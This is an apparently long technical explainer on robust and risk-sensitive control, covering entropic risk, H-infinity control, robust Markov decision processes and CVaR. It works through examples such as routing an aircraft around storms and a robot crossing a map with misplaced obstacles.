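| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.556 | 0.029 | 0.527 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.307 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 3.72 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 47.7 | 2.33 |

At λ = 1 the entropic cost becomes infinite, because the factor exp(w²/2) exactly cancels the decay of the normal density and the integral diverges. If the adversary raises the variance to s, its gain after subtracting the relative-entropy penalty is ½(1 + log s), which grows without limit.

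The identity also gives a guarantee for every model Q:

E_Q(C) ≤ entropic cost + (1/λ) · KL(Q, P).

If the true variance is 1.5, for instance, the guaranteed upper bound on the expected cost at λ = 0.5 is 0.788, and the actual expected cost is 0.75. As with CVaR, the guarantee applies only to the expected cost. If the true variance is 2, the entropic cost at λ = 0.5 is infinite.

An engineer may prefer to limit the adversary's divergence instead of penalizing it. Petersen shows that the worst expected cost is the minimum, over all penalty rates, of the penalized problem's value plus the rate times the limit. In the same example, a limit of ½ gives a worst-case cost of 1.573. An adversary who can only shift the mean of the noise can reach a cost of only 1 under that limit, so the KL set is more pessimistic than necessary if the engineer fears only a constant push.

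### Longer runs and H-infinity control

The limit on λ tightens as the number of steps grows. Suppose the cost at each step is ½x² + ½u², with v = 1, and write the lowest entropic cost from position x as ½Px² plus a constant. At each step backwards, the noise raises the weight P to S = P/(1 − λP), and the best steering then gives a weight of 1 + S/(1 + S) one step earlier. At λ = 0.6, P rises from 1 to 1.71 after one step back. λP then exceeds 1, so the cost is finite for a run with one disturbance and infinite for a run with two. It stays finite for runs of every finite length only when λ is at most 0.5. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) states that, for finite runs in general, the adversary's gains from larger disturbances grow faster than the penalty on them once λ passes a certain value.

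The limit of 0.5 can be interpreted without probabilities. H-infinity control treats disturbances as arbitrary signals and limits the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. For the vehicle, this ratio is the sum of x² + u² over all steps divided by the sum of w². The table shows the long-run controller u = −kx for three values of λ. In the last column, the true motion is x′ = ax + u + w, while the model assumes a = 1.

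| λ | Steering gain k | Largest energy ratio | Unstable once a reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0.618 | 3.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.884 | 2.28 | 1.88 |
| Approaching 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No controller of this form can bring the ratio below 2, and the exponential cost breaks down at λ = 1/2. Many controllers can satisfy a given H-infinity bound. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, proved that, in general, the one that maximises a certain integral, which control theorists also call entropy, is the long-run optimal controller for an exponential cost. *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988) describes all the controllers that satisfy the bound, using two matrix equations.

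An exponential cost does not restore a universal stability margin in Doyle's setting, because as λ falls to zero the controller approaches the ordinary one, whose margin can be arbitrarily small. Petersen therefore specifies the model error to guard against as part of the problem. In his example, a two-state system with noisy measurements has an actuator whose true strength may be anywhere from half to one and a half times the modelled value. The adversary's budget grows with the size of the commands, because an actuator error does more harm when the commands are large. The cost bound is lowest when the multiplier on the budget constraint is 1.17. The ordinary controller performs slightly better when the actuator matches the model, but the robust one performs much better over the range as a whole.

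### Economists who distrust their forecasts

Economists use the same mathematics to describe people who doubt their own forecasts. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, consider a decision-maker with a linear model and a quadratic objective. In one version, the decision-maker trusts the model but evaluates the future with entropic risk. In the other, an adversary shifts the mean of each shock and incurs a quadratic penalty for doing so. Hansen and Sargent show that the two versions have the same decision rule when the penalty coefficient is the reciprocal of the risk parameter. The values of the two versions differ by a constant, which does not affect decisions.

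They also recover a form of the certainty equivalence that fails in Jacobson's problem. The decision-maker can first find the best plan for a known future, exactly as in the ordinary problem, and then insert forecasts from the adversary's distorted model instead of the nominal one. The noise variance matters only because it affects the distortion.

One of their examples is a household that divides its income between consumption and saving. The income process is a simplified version of a model fitted to post-war US data. If the household does not fear misspecification, it expects the gap between its consumption and a fixed ideal level to stay the same. With a risk parameter of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is small because it is measured per unit of squared consumption, the household saves more at first, and its nominal model predicts that the gap will shrink by 0.24% per period. A household that does not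 fear misspecification but has a discount factor of 0.9995 instead of 0.9971 would behave identically. Consumption and saving data alone therefore cannot distinguish distrust of the model from patience, although the two have different implications for asset prices.

These results concern a particular adversary in a linear model. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) connects several games with entropy limits to max-min expected utility, an economic theory in which people judge each option by the worst model in a set.

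### The same link in Markov decision processes

The link does not depend on linear dynamics or normal noise, though they make the algebra easy. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove a version for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. In a soft-robust MDP, the adversary may choose any transition kernel at every step but incurs a penalty for departing from the nominal one. In their risk-sensitive MDP, the kernel is fixed and a convex risk measure evaluates the next state's value. If the penalty is the one in the risk measure's dual form, every stationary policy has the same value in both problems. The optimal values are also equal, and a deterministic stationary policy attains them.

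With a KL penalty, the optimal value satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/β) · log Σ P(s, a, s′) · exp(−βV(s′)) },

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and β plays the role of λ. A penalty of zero inside a set and infinity outside it gives an ordinary robust MDP with a hard ambiguity set at each step, as in the aircraft case in the next section.

This is a nested risk measure with the same β at every step. Applying entropic risk once to the discounted total would multiply β by γ at each step, so risk aversion would decrease over time. The definition takes a plain average over the policy's random choices, whereas earlier nested measures penalised that randomness and had equivalent ambiguity sets that depended on the policy. The new and earlier definitions agree for deterministic policies.

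Zhang and colleagues prove that policy gradient, which improves a policy in small steps, reaches the optimum if the gradients are exact and the policy visits every state when run under the worst-case kernel. Estimating these gradients from data is hard because the formula requires runs under the worst-case kernel, while the data come from the nominal one. For recorded data, they propose another algorithm, which learns the average of exp(−βV) directly and then takes the logarithm.

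### How much caution to choose

The equivalence does not determine λ. The breakdown point sets an upper limit, but a λ just below it produces a controller designed for extreme disturbances. In the w²/2 example, a controller with λ = 0.99 is designed for noise with a hundred times the nominal variance.

Economists often choose λ using a detection-error probability, a method that Evan Anderson developed with Hansen and Sargent. For each candidate λ, the analyst computes the worst-case model and considers a likelihood-ratio test between it and the nominal model, using as many observations as are available. The detection-error probability is the average of the test's two error rates. It is 50% when the models are indistinguishable and close to zero when they are easy to tell apart with that much data. The analyst then picks the largest λ for which the probability stays above some threshold, such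 as 10%.

In the w²/2 example with λ = 0.5, the test compares a nominal variance of 1 with a worst-case variance of 2. After 20 observations, it wrongly rejects the nominal model 11.6% of the time and wrongly accepts it 16.3% of the time, an average of about 14%. After 100 observations the average is below 1%, so a worst case this severe is no longer plausible. To return to 14% with 100 observations, the analyst must lower λ to about 0.26, which gives a worst-case variance of 1.36.

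This makes sense when the model error comes from a small sample. It is less convincing when the error does not show up in the data, for example because conditions change after the data are collected. More observations would then lower λ without making the model safer.

Learning from data provides a different consideration. The number of samples in Zhang and colleagues' bound contains the factor

(exp(β/(1 − γ)) / β)²,

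which is smallest at β = 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by about 120. They recommend a β of roughly the same size as 1 − γ, but this makes learning easier and does not show that the policy is robust enough. They also do not know whether the exponential growth is unavoidable, although related results suggest that it is. The growth of the factor as β approaches zero probably reflects the proof, since the problem then approaches the risk-neutral one, whose bound has no such factor.

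### Several models, all of them possibly wrong

A decision-maker may have more than one serious model and still suspect that none is right. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call these structured models. All other distributions are unstructured, and the decision-maker uses them only to protect against the structured models being wrong. With a KL penalty, the value of an option is its lowest entropic value across the structured models.

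The bet from the first section, which pays 10 or loses 20, shows how the two concerns combine. Suppose there are two structured models, which give the loss probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, and that λ = 0.05. Someone who considers only the first model, but fears that it is misspecified, values the bet at 6.79. Someone who considers both models, and trusts that one of them is right, values it at the lower of the two means, 7. Both prefer the bet to the safe 5. Someone who considers both models and fears that both are misspecified values the bet at 4.03 and takes the safe 5.

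Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the general form of this rule from axioms about two rankings. The first includes only comparisons that hold under every structured model, allowing for misspecification, so it leaves some options unranked. The second covers all options. It agrees with the first wherever the first gives a ranking, and otherwise places a sure outcome above an uncertain one. They also prove that the only rule in this class that is neutral about misspecification is to judge options by their worst mean across the structured models. On this view, an ordinary robust method with a hard ambiguity set protects against not knowing which model in the set is right, but not against all of them being wrong.

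Replacing KL with a quadratic penalty leads to mean-variance utility and corrects that utility's failure to be monotone. At c = 1, the mean-variance formula gives the bet a value of −34.25 because it implicitly assigns the loss a probability above 1. Restricting the adversary to valid probabilities raises the value to −15.25.

The axioms do not determine how to combine the two concerns over several steps. Hansen and Sargent (2022) warn in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* that enlarging the set of structured models to make it rectangular and then adding a fear of misspecification can make the decision problem degenerate.

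### Outcomes the model rules out

Entropic risk ignores outcomes with nominal probability zero, because the adversary's penalty for making them possible would be infinite. Even with normal noise, which makes every value of w possible, the adversary can act only where the model contains noise. In Hansen and Sargent's household example, income is random and the interest rate is fixed, so the household prepares for bad income forecasts but never for a lower return on its savings.

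Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues state this blind spot as an explicit axiom. If every structured model gives probability 1 to two options having the same result, the decision-maker must be indifferent between them. One remedy within their framework is to add a structured model in which the missing event can happen, but someone has to think of the event first. Wasserstein ambiguity sets, which the portfolio case below uses, can include distributions that give probability to outcomes the nominal model excludes.

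## An aircraft routed around storms of uncertain probability

In the previous section, the adversary could choose any kernel but was penalized for departing from the nominal one. A standard robust MDP instead restricts the adversary to an ambiguity set and applies no penalty within it. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) shows how to solve such problems by dynamic programming. Its example is an aircraft whose direct route may cross a storm.

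### The flight and the forecast

*Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, reports that the main US storm forecast for route planning at the time had a false alarm rate of 75% and caught only 28% of storms. The aviation regulator wanted a false alarm rate of at most 20% and a detection rate of at least 80%. Planners still treated forecast storm zones as closed, so aircraft took long detours around airspace that often turned out to be clear.

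In the example from *Hierarchical Control of Semi-Autonomous Teams Under Uncertainty (HICST)* (Varaiya, 2004), the aircraft has to fly 360 nautical miles at 480 knots, which takes 45 minutes on the direct route. A zone about 160 miles along the route, 8 miles deep and 384 miles wide, is either stormy or clear. Every 15 minutes, the weather there switches with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays the same. The pilot learns the current weather at each update and can then change course. Each state of the MDP combines one of 210 grid positions with one of the two weather conditions, giving 420 states. The aim is to minimise the expected delay.

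A conservative policy of always flying around the zone adds 51.5% to the flight time. The ordinary policy, which is optimal for the nominal probabilities, adds 8.02% on average if those probabilities are right.

The robust policy minimises the worst expected delay over a set of weather models. For this set, Nilim and El Ghaoui use a likelihood region, which contains every transition matrix that gives the recorded weather a likelihood at or above some threshold. An earlier short version of their paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, argues that separate intervals around each probability can describe statistical error very poorly and lead to overcautious policies. Grand-Clément notes that if the region contains the true transition probabilities with a probability of 95%, the policy does at least as well as its calculated worst case with at least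 that probability.

Varaiya expresses the size of the region as an uncertainty level, from 0% (only the estimate) to 100% (every possible matrix). At a level of 5%, the probability of a new storm can rise from 0.10 to about 0.22. The ordinary policy's worst-case delay then rises from 8% to 25%, while the robust policy's rises only to about 14%. At a level of about 70%, where the probability of a new storm can reach 0.81, the ordinary policy does no better than always flying around the zone.

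A planner also has to guess the right level. Varaiya therefore took robust policies designed for levels of 15% and 55% and tested them at other levels. The ordinary policy beat them only when the true level was below 1%. The robust calculation took about 8 seconds on a standard computer of the time, compared with 4 for the ordinary one.

These delays are calculated worst cases, not measurements from flights. The robust policy has the lowest worst-case delay by definition, so only the size of its advantage is informative, and that size is less certain than it appears from the figures. Suppose the zone is clear at take-off and the aircraft flies straight until the first update. If a storm has formed by then, the shortest detour makes the whole flight 596 miles, a delay of 65%. The average delay is therefore 6.5% at a storm probability of 0.10, reasonably close to the reported 8%, but 14% at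 0.22, far below the reported 25%. This rough check ignores the grid and later changes in the weather, which may explain part of the gap. Nilim and colleagues report the same 8.02% for a version with a finer grid, in which a new storm has a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.10. More frequent storms should cause longer delays, so one of the two descriptions probably contains an error.

### The robust Bellman equation

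Dynamic programming works backwards from the destination. Let Vₜ(s) be the lowest expected cost of the rest of the flight from state s at step t, and c(s, a) the cost of the current step. The ordinary Bellman equation is

Vₜ(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) }.

The robust Bellman equation replaces the known probabilities with the worst ones in a set 𝒫(s, a):

Vₜ(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) }.

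The first decision of the flight, whether to fly straight or turn 10 degrees towards one end of the zone, shows the effect. Under the same simplifications as in the rough check, turning adds a 0.8% delay if the zone stays clear, but reduces the delay in a storm from 65.5% to 59.9%. At a storm probability of 0.10, flying straight has the lower average delay, 6.5% against 6.7%. At 0.22, the worst probability in the region, turning has the lower average delay, 13.8% against 14.4%, so the robust policy is to turn.

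Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, developed the same theory in parallel, and both journal articles appeared in 2005. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, treat the two articles as the joint foundation of the field. Iyengar objected that an early report by Nilim and El Ghaoui stated the robust equation without proving that its solution was the worst-case value. Nilim and El Ghaoui's later work includes a proof, but Iyengar's version makes the role of rectangularity clearer.

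Take a policy that chooses action a in state s. The adversary chooses the probabilities p for the current step and a collection K of kernels for all later steps. Write J(s′, K) for the expected cost of the later steps from s′. The worst-case cost is

max over p and K of { c(s, a) + Σ p(s′) · J(s′, K) }.

If the set is rectangular, the adversary can combine any p with any K. It can also choose the later kernels separately for each next state, so a single K can be the worst one for every s′ at once. The maximum over K can therefore move inside the sum:

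max over p of { c(s, a) + Σ p(s′) · [max over K of J(s′, K)] }.

The term in square brackets is the worst-case cost from s′, which the backward calculation has already found. Minimising over the current action and all later ones then gives the robust Bellman equation. Since only the current state matters, the best policy can ignore earlier states and actions. It also doesn't need to randomise when the adversary can choose separately for each state and action.

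Without rectangularity, the same K must apply to every next state, and the choice of p may restrict K. The robust equation then gives only an upper bound on the worst-case cost, because it adds up worst cases that cannot all occur together.

Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green, in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, learns first whether it is green, and later learns its colour. A bet that pays 1 on red has an expected value of 1/3 whatever the proportions. But a rectangular set lets the adversary use a different urn at each stage. At the first stage, the adversary can make all 60 other balls green, so the chance of drawing a ball that is not green is 1/3. At the second stage, it can make all 60 blue, so the chance that such a ball is red is also 1/3. The calculated worst-case expected value is the product, 1/9, which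 none of the possible urns could produce.

### One weather model for the whole sky

The storm example has the same defect. A single weather matrix applies wherever the aircraft is, but the robust equation allows the adversary to make storms more likely on one heading than on another, and to change the probabilities at every update. The adversary can also combine the worst chance of a new storm with the worst chance that an existing storm persists, even if the data make that combination implausible.

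Nilim and El Ghaoui acknowledge part of this gap. They estimate the likelihood region as if the matrix were fixed, which makes the statistics much easier, and then solve the problem in which the matrix may change at every step. The result is an upper bound on the worst-case delay with a fixed matrix. With discounted costs, the difference between the two problems shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows and disappears for an infinite horizon. The difference may not be small for a flight with only a few weather updates and no discounting.

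Whether it is realistic to let the kernel change between visits to the same state depends on how quickly conditions change. Iyengar notes that conditions in a road network may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, whereas a packet in a data network can return long before conditions change. Rectangularity therefore suits road networks better than data networks.

### What is hard without a rectangular set

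With a rectangular set, finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy is itself an MDP, in which the adversary's actions are probability distributions. Grand-Clément uses this to explain why robust MDPs are tractable. The adversary, like the controller, can choose separately in each state, which it could not do if constraints linked the states.

Such links can make it NP-hard even to evaluate a fixed policy. In the proof, the states are cities, the agent earns 1 whenever it is at home, and the adversary chooses where the agent goes next. The only constraints are that moves follow existing roads and that the probabilities of moving into each city add up to 1, as do the probabilities of leaving it. The adversary minimizes the return by keeping the agent away from home for as long as possible. The return can reach its lowest conceivable value only if the roads allow a round trip that visits every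 city exactly once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows why values for individual states may not be enough. The expected rewards in two states depend on the same unknown probability p, which lies between 0 and 1. In the first state, the best action has an expected reward of 1 − p. In the second, the agent can choose a guaranteed reward of 0 or a gamble with an expected reward of 2p − 1. The run ends after one reward.

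An agent that starts in the second state should take the sure 0, because the gamble may be worth −1. If the agent instead starts in either state with equal probability, always taking the sure 0 in the second state guarantees an average of only 0, since p may be 1, and always gambling guarantees no more, since p may be 0. Choosing between the two with a fair coin guarantees 0.25, because any p that lowers the reward in one state raises it in the other. The best action in the second state therefore depends on the chance of starting in the first, and no policy is best for every starting distribution.

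Grand-Clément also shows that, in some sense, rectangularity is the weakest assumption that guarantees the convenient properties of robust MDPs. But if the uncertainty set is rectangular by state and not by action, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. In one two-state example, the best stationary policy chooses the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

### Nested risk solves the same equation

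A planner who trusts the weather model but dislikes long delays might use nested CVaR. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that minimising a nested risk measure composed of certain coherent measures, such as CVaR, is equivalent to solving a robust MDP.

Consider one step, with nominal probabilities P(s, a, s′) and later costs V(s′). By the dual representation from the first section, CVaR is the worst expected cost when an adversary can multiply each probability by at most 1/α. The adversary fills the most expensive states up to that limit until the total reaches 1, and so averages the worst share α of the outcomes:

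CVaR(V(s′)) = max over q of Σ q(s′) · V(s′), with 0 ≤ q(s′) ≤ P(s, a, s′)/α and Σ q(s′) = 1.

Nested CVaR applies this at every step:

Vₜ(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + CVaR(Vₜ₊₁(s′)) }.

Replacing CVaR with the maximum gives the robust Bellman equation, where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed q. The limits apply separately to each state and action, so the set is rectangular, and working backwards extends the equality to any number of steps. A planner who wants both kinds of protection can apply the limits to every kernel in an ambiguity set, which still gives a rectangular robust MDP.

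The CVaR set with α = 0.45 allows the probability of a new storm to rise from 0.10 to 0.22, the same limit as the likelihood region at the 5% level, so the pilot would turn by 10 degrees with either set. Once a storm has started, the likelihood region allows it to persist with a probability of at most about 0.97, whereas the CVaR set allows it to persist with certainty, because 0.9/0.45 exceeds 1. Unlike the likelihood region, the CVaR set also does not shrink as weather records accumulate.

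### Ten risky steps

The equivalence also explains why nested risk can be so cautious. Suppose a run has ten independent steps, each of which costs 1 with probability 0.1. The expected total is 1. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average total over the worst tenth of runs. That tenth includes every run with a total of 3 or more (probability 0.070) and some with a total of 2, so the CVaR is 2.85.

Nested CVaR at the same α treats the cost at every step as certain, because it can raise that cost's probability from 0.1 to 0.1/0.1 = 1. It therefore values the run at 10, a total that has a probability of one in ten billion under the nominal model. To avoid the run, someone who minimises expected cost would accept a certain cost of up to 1, someone who uses static CVaR up to 2.85, and someone who uses nested CVaR up to 10.

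Under nested CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by ten at each step, and by up to 10¹⁰ over the run. Under static CVaR, it can multiply the probability of a whole run by at most ten. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, interpret this limit as a budget for model errors.

A larger α at each step makes nested CVaR less cautious, but the right value depends on the length of the run. With α = 0.35, nested CVaR matches static CVaR at 0.1 for ten steps, at about 2.85. For a hundred steps, nested CVaR gives 28.5, while static CVaR gives only 15.5 because good and bad steps cancel out more over a longer run.

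### Limiting the adversary

Ordinary robust MDPs can be overcautious for the same reason, since a rectangular set lets every parameter take its worst value at once. In 2012 Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu proposed limiting the number of times the parameters may deviate from nominal values, under the motto "lightning does not strike twice". In the ten-step example, suppose a deviation raises the probability of a cost from 0.1 to 1. With at most two deviations, the worst expected total is 2 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.8, and with three it is 3.7.

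The limit on deviations makes the probabilities allowed at one step depend on what happened at the others, so the set is no longer rectangular. Dynamic programming still works if the controller can observe each deviation, because the state can then include k, the number of deviations left. At each step, the adversary either keeps the nominal probabilities and leaves k unchanged, or deviates and reduces k by one. A limit of D deviations multiplies the number of states by D + 1.

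Such a limit is reasonable when deviations have separate causes. If each of ten parameters has an independent 5% chance of deviating, the chance that more than two deviate is 1.2%. The limit is much less convincing for the storm, where one wrong weather matrix would affect the whole flight.

Another approach keeps the rectangular set but also considers performance under the nominal model. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, compute all the policies for which neither nominal nor worst-case performance can improve without worsening the other. In the storm example, turning by 10 degrees adds 0.1 percentage points to the nominal delay and cuts the worst-case delay by 0.6 points, and a planner who sees both numbers can decide whether that is worthwhile. Robustness sometimes reduces nominal performance much more. In Iyengar's preliminary tests on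 problems of deciding when to stop, robust policies for a 95% confidence level earned about 15% less nominal reward than ordinary policies, but more than 2.5 times their worst-case reward.

### Plans that survive a second look

The best argument for nested risk is that its plans stay consistent over time, meaning that when the pilot reaches a later state, the rest of the original plan is still optimal. Static CVaR does not guarantee this. Suppose the zone is clear with probability one half, causing no delay. If there is a storm, the pilot can take a detour that adds 40 minutes, or wait and lose either nothing or 60 minutes, with equal probability.

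Before take-off, a pilot who minimises static CVaR at α = 0.5 plans to wait if there is a storm. A quarter of all runs then have a delay of 60 minutes and the rest have none, so the worst half average 30 minutes, compared with 40 for the detour. But once there is a storm, a pilot who applies CVaR at 0.5 to the rest of the flight prefers the detour, because waiting causes a 60-minute delay in the worst half of outcomes. Reconsidering therefore leads to the plan that looked worse before take-off. A pilot who minimises nested CVaR chooses the detour both before take-off and during the storm.

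Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel argue more generally that relying on Bellman's principle determines how a planner can account for the risk of the total return. Nested CVaR is consistent, but it can still give the wrong decision for the flight as a whole. If the pilot cares about the worst half of all flights, waiting is better, and the pilot has to either stick to the original plan or adjust α along the way. In this example, the worst half of all flights are those with a storm, so α should be 1 once a storm appears. The pilot should then compare plain averages, which are a 30-minute delay for waiting and a 40-minute delay for the detour.

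## A robot crossing a map with misplaced obstacles

A planner that applies CVaR once, to the total cost of a run, faces a weaker adversary than one that applies it at every step. Chow and colleagues tested the first kind of planner on a map that contained errors. A simulated vehicle had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells, 80 of which held obstacles, leaving 3,312 states. Each move to one of the four neighbouring cells cost 1, for fuel, and hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the run. With probability 0.05, the vehicle moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. The discount factor was 0.95.

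Chow and colleagues computed two policies on the original map, one that minimised the expected cost and one that minimised static CVaR at α = 0.11. They then made 20 altered maps, moving each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times on every map.

| Result on the altered maps | Risk-neutral policy | CVaR policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs out of 400 | More than 120 | 5 |
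| Mean cost of successful runs | 18.137 | 18.878 |

The cautious route's cost is only 4% higher, but this understates its extra length because later moves are discounted. The two costs correspond to roughly 46 and 56 moves. The start and the destination are 48 cells apart, so 46 moves is slightly too few for the experiment as described, and the description probably omits some detail.

### How much the test shows

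The 400 runs are not independent, because an obstacle that moves onto the route can ruin all 20 runs on that map. The 120 failures may therefore come from only six or seven maps. All 20 maps are also variants of one original, and the test included only one cautious value of α. Chow and colleagues don't report failures separately for the original map, so it's unclear how many crashes the misplaced obstacles caused and how many random moves would have caused anyway.

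The results also depend on the crash penalty. With discounting, a run that crashes after k moves has a total cost of 20 + 20 × 0.95ᵏ. A crash after 30 moves gives a cost of 24.3, not much more than the 18.1 of a successful run, so the risk-neutral planner gained little by keeping away from obstacles late in the route. A higher penalty would probably have made it keep farther from them and narrowed the gap.

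Even with this low penalty for crashing, the CVaR policy seems to have had the lower average cost on the altered maps. If the crashes happened after about 30 moves, the mean cost over all runs, including failures, is about 20.0 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.9 for the CVaR policy. The experiment is therefore an example of a risk measure protecting the average against a wrong model. It does not show that CVaR is the best way to do this, because it included no other robust method, not even simply treating every cell next to an obstacle as blocked. The CVaR policy also may not have had the best possible CVaR, because the algorithm that computed it has a flaw, which the next section explains.

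### A budget for the whole run

Chow and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such protection, their Proposition 1. Take a fixed policy and runs of T steps with total cost C. At each step t, an adversary multiplies the nominal transition probabilities by factors δₜ, which must leave a valid probability distribution. Along every possible run, the product of the factors must stay within a budget:

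δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ 1/α.

According to the proposition, the highest expected cost the adversary can cause is the static CVaR of C at level α. At α = 0.11 the budget is about 9.1, so the adversary can make one unlucky move nine times as likely, or each of two unlucky moves three times as likely.

One half of the proof is short. Write W for the product of the factors along a run. The expected cost under the changed probabilities is

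Σ P(run) · W(run) · C(run),

where the sum covers all runs. The weights W are never negative and never exceed 1/α, and their average under P is 1 because the changed probabilities add up to 1. These are exactly the conditions on the weights in the dual representation of CVaR. The adversary therefore cannot push the expected cost above CVaR.

The other half has to show that the adversary can reach CVaR. Here the proof replaces the products of factors with arbitrary weights on whole runs that meet the same conditions, and CVaR is by definition the maximum over those. This step works only if every such set of weights can come from factors chosen one step at a time. It can, provided that the factors may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a history h, let M(h) be the average of W over all the ways the run may continue under the nominal model. The factor for moving on to state s′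 is then

M(h, s′) / M(h).

At each step these factors average to 1, so the changed probabilities are valid. Along a run, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves W. (If M(h) is zero, the adversary never reaches h, and the factor is irrelevant.)

In Proposition 1, however, the factors depend only on the time and the latest state and action. Grand-Clément gives the corrected version, in which the adversary's transition probabilities may depend on the history. The resulting ambiguity set is not rectangular, because the budget links the choices made in different states.

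### Two coin tosses

A small calculation shows that the adversary's memory matters. A run begins with the toss of a fair coin, passes through a middle state that is the same after heads and after tails, and ends with a second fair toss. Each heads costs 1. The total is 2 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2, and 0 with probability 1/4. At α = 3/4, the worst three quarters of the runs are all those with at least one heads, so

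CVaR = (1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1) / (3/4) = 4/3.

The budget 1/α is also 4/3, so the adversary can raise the probability of any of the four sequences of heads and tails from its nominal 1/4 to at most 1/3.

An adversary with memory raises the probability of heads on the first toss to 2/3. It then leaves the second toss fair if the first was heads, and makes heads certain if the first was tails. The sequences HH, HT and TH each have a probability of 1/3, TT is impossible, and the expected cost is (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3, the same as CVaR.

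An adversary that sees only the current state must choose one probability of heads, p, for the first toss and another, q, for the second, whatever the first result was. The limit on two heads gives pq ≤ 1/3. The limits on the two sequences that end in heads give q = pq + (1 − p)q ≤ 2/3, and in the same way p ≤ 2/3. The product (2/3 − p)(2/3 − q) is therefore not negative. Expanding it gives

p + q ≤ (3/2) · (4/9 + pq) ≤ 7/6.

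The choice p = 1/2 and q = 2/3 reaches this limit, so the highest expected cost is 7/6, less than the CVaR of 4/3. If both tosses use the same coin, so that p = q, the highest expected cost the adversary can cause is even lower.

| What the adversary can do | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing (both tosses are fair) | 1 |
| Choose one bias for both tosses | 1.155 |
| Choose a separate bias for each toss | 1.167 |
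| Choose the second bias after seeing the first toss | 1.333 |

The guarantee still holds, because CVaR is an upper limit on the expected cost for every adversary in the table, though the equality fails. Many real model errors are more like a biased coin than an opponent who remembers earlier tosses, and CVaR is more cautious against those errors than its budget requires.

*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the game in which one number, y, tracks the budget, so the adversary does not need to remember the whole history. This number starts at α and is multiplied by each factor the adversary uses, and no factor may exceed 1/y. In the coin example, y starts at 3/4. Heads on the first toss has a factor of 4/3, so y becomes 1 and the adversary can change nothing more. Tails has a factor of 2/3, so y falls to 1/2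 and the adversary can double the probability of heads on the second toss.

Rigter and colleagues also point out that several policies can share the best CVaR. In their example, one move leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1 the adversary makes that state certain, so every run through the good state gets zero weight. The policy's behaviour after the good state then has no effect on CVaR, as long as the costs there stay below those in the tail. They recommend choosing the policy with the lowest expected cost among those with the best CVaR.

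### Obstacles in cells the model calls free

The dual form is still a common argument for using CVaR against model error. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, calls the connection well established and bases its method on it. But reweighting cannot give positive probability to an event to which the model assigns zero probability, as Godbout and Durand (2025) also point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

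The proposition does not cover the errors in the grid-world test. On the original map, a vehicle that enters a free cell has no chance of crashing there, but if an obstacle has moved into that cell, the vehicle is certain to crash. The proposition therefore does not explain why the cautious policy did so well on the altered maps.

A more likely explanation is that leaving a free cell between the route and the obstacles protected against both random moves and misplaced obstacles. If all four directions are equally likely, a vehicle passing directly beside an obstacle has a 1.25% chance of slipping into it. With one free cell in between, a crash takes two such slips in a row, with a probability of about 0.016%. A planner who cares about the worst 11% of runs therefore has a strong reason to leave that gap, which also keeps the route clear when an obstacle moves by one cell. An obstacle right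 beside the route moves onto it with probability 1/8. Three such obstacles would block the route on a third of the maps, close to the failure rate of the risk-neutral policy.

Caution would not have helped with some other map errors. A planner that guards against random slips tends to route the vehicle through wide free areas, so if a new obstacle had appeared in the middle of one, the cautious vehicle might have driven straight into it.

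### A small error at every step

An error can also exceed the budget, and over a long run even a modest error can do so. In the previous section's example, each step independently costs 1 with a nominal probability of 0.1. Suppose the true probability is higher, and the same at every step. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is an upper bound on the true expected cost only while that probability stays below the value in the last column.

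| Steps | Nominal expected cost | Static CVaR, α = 0.1 | Highest true probability covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.85 | 0.285 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.5 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 117 | 0.117 |

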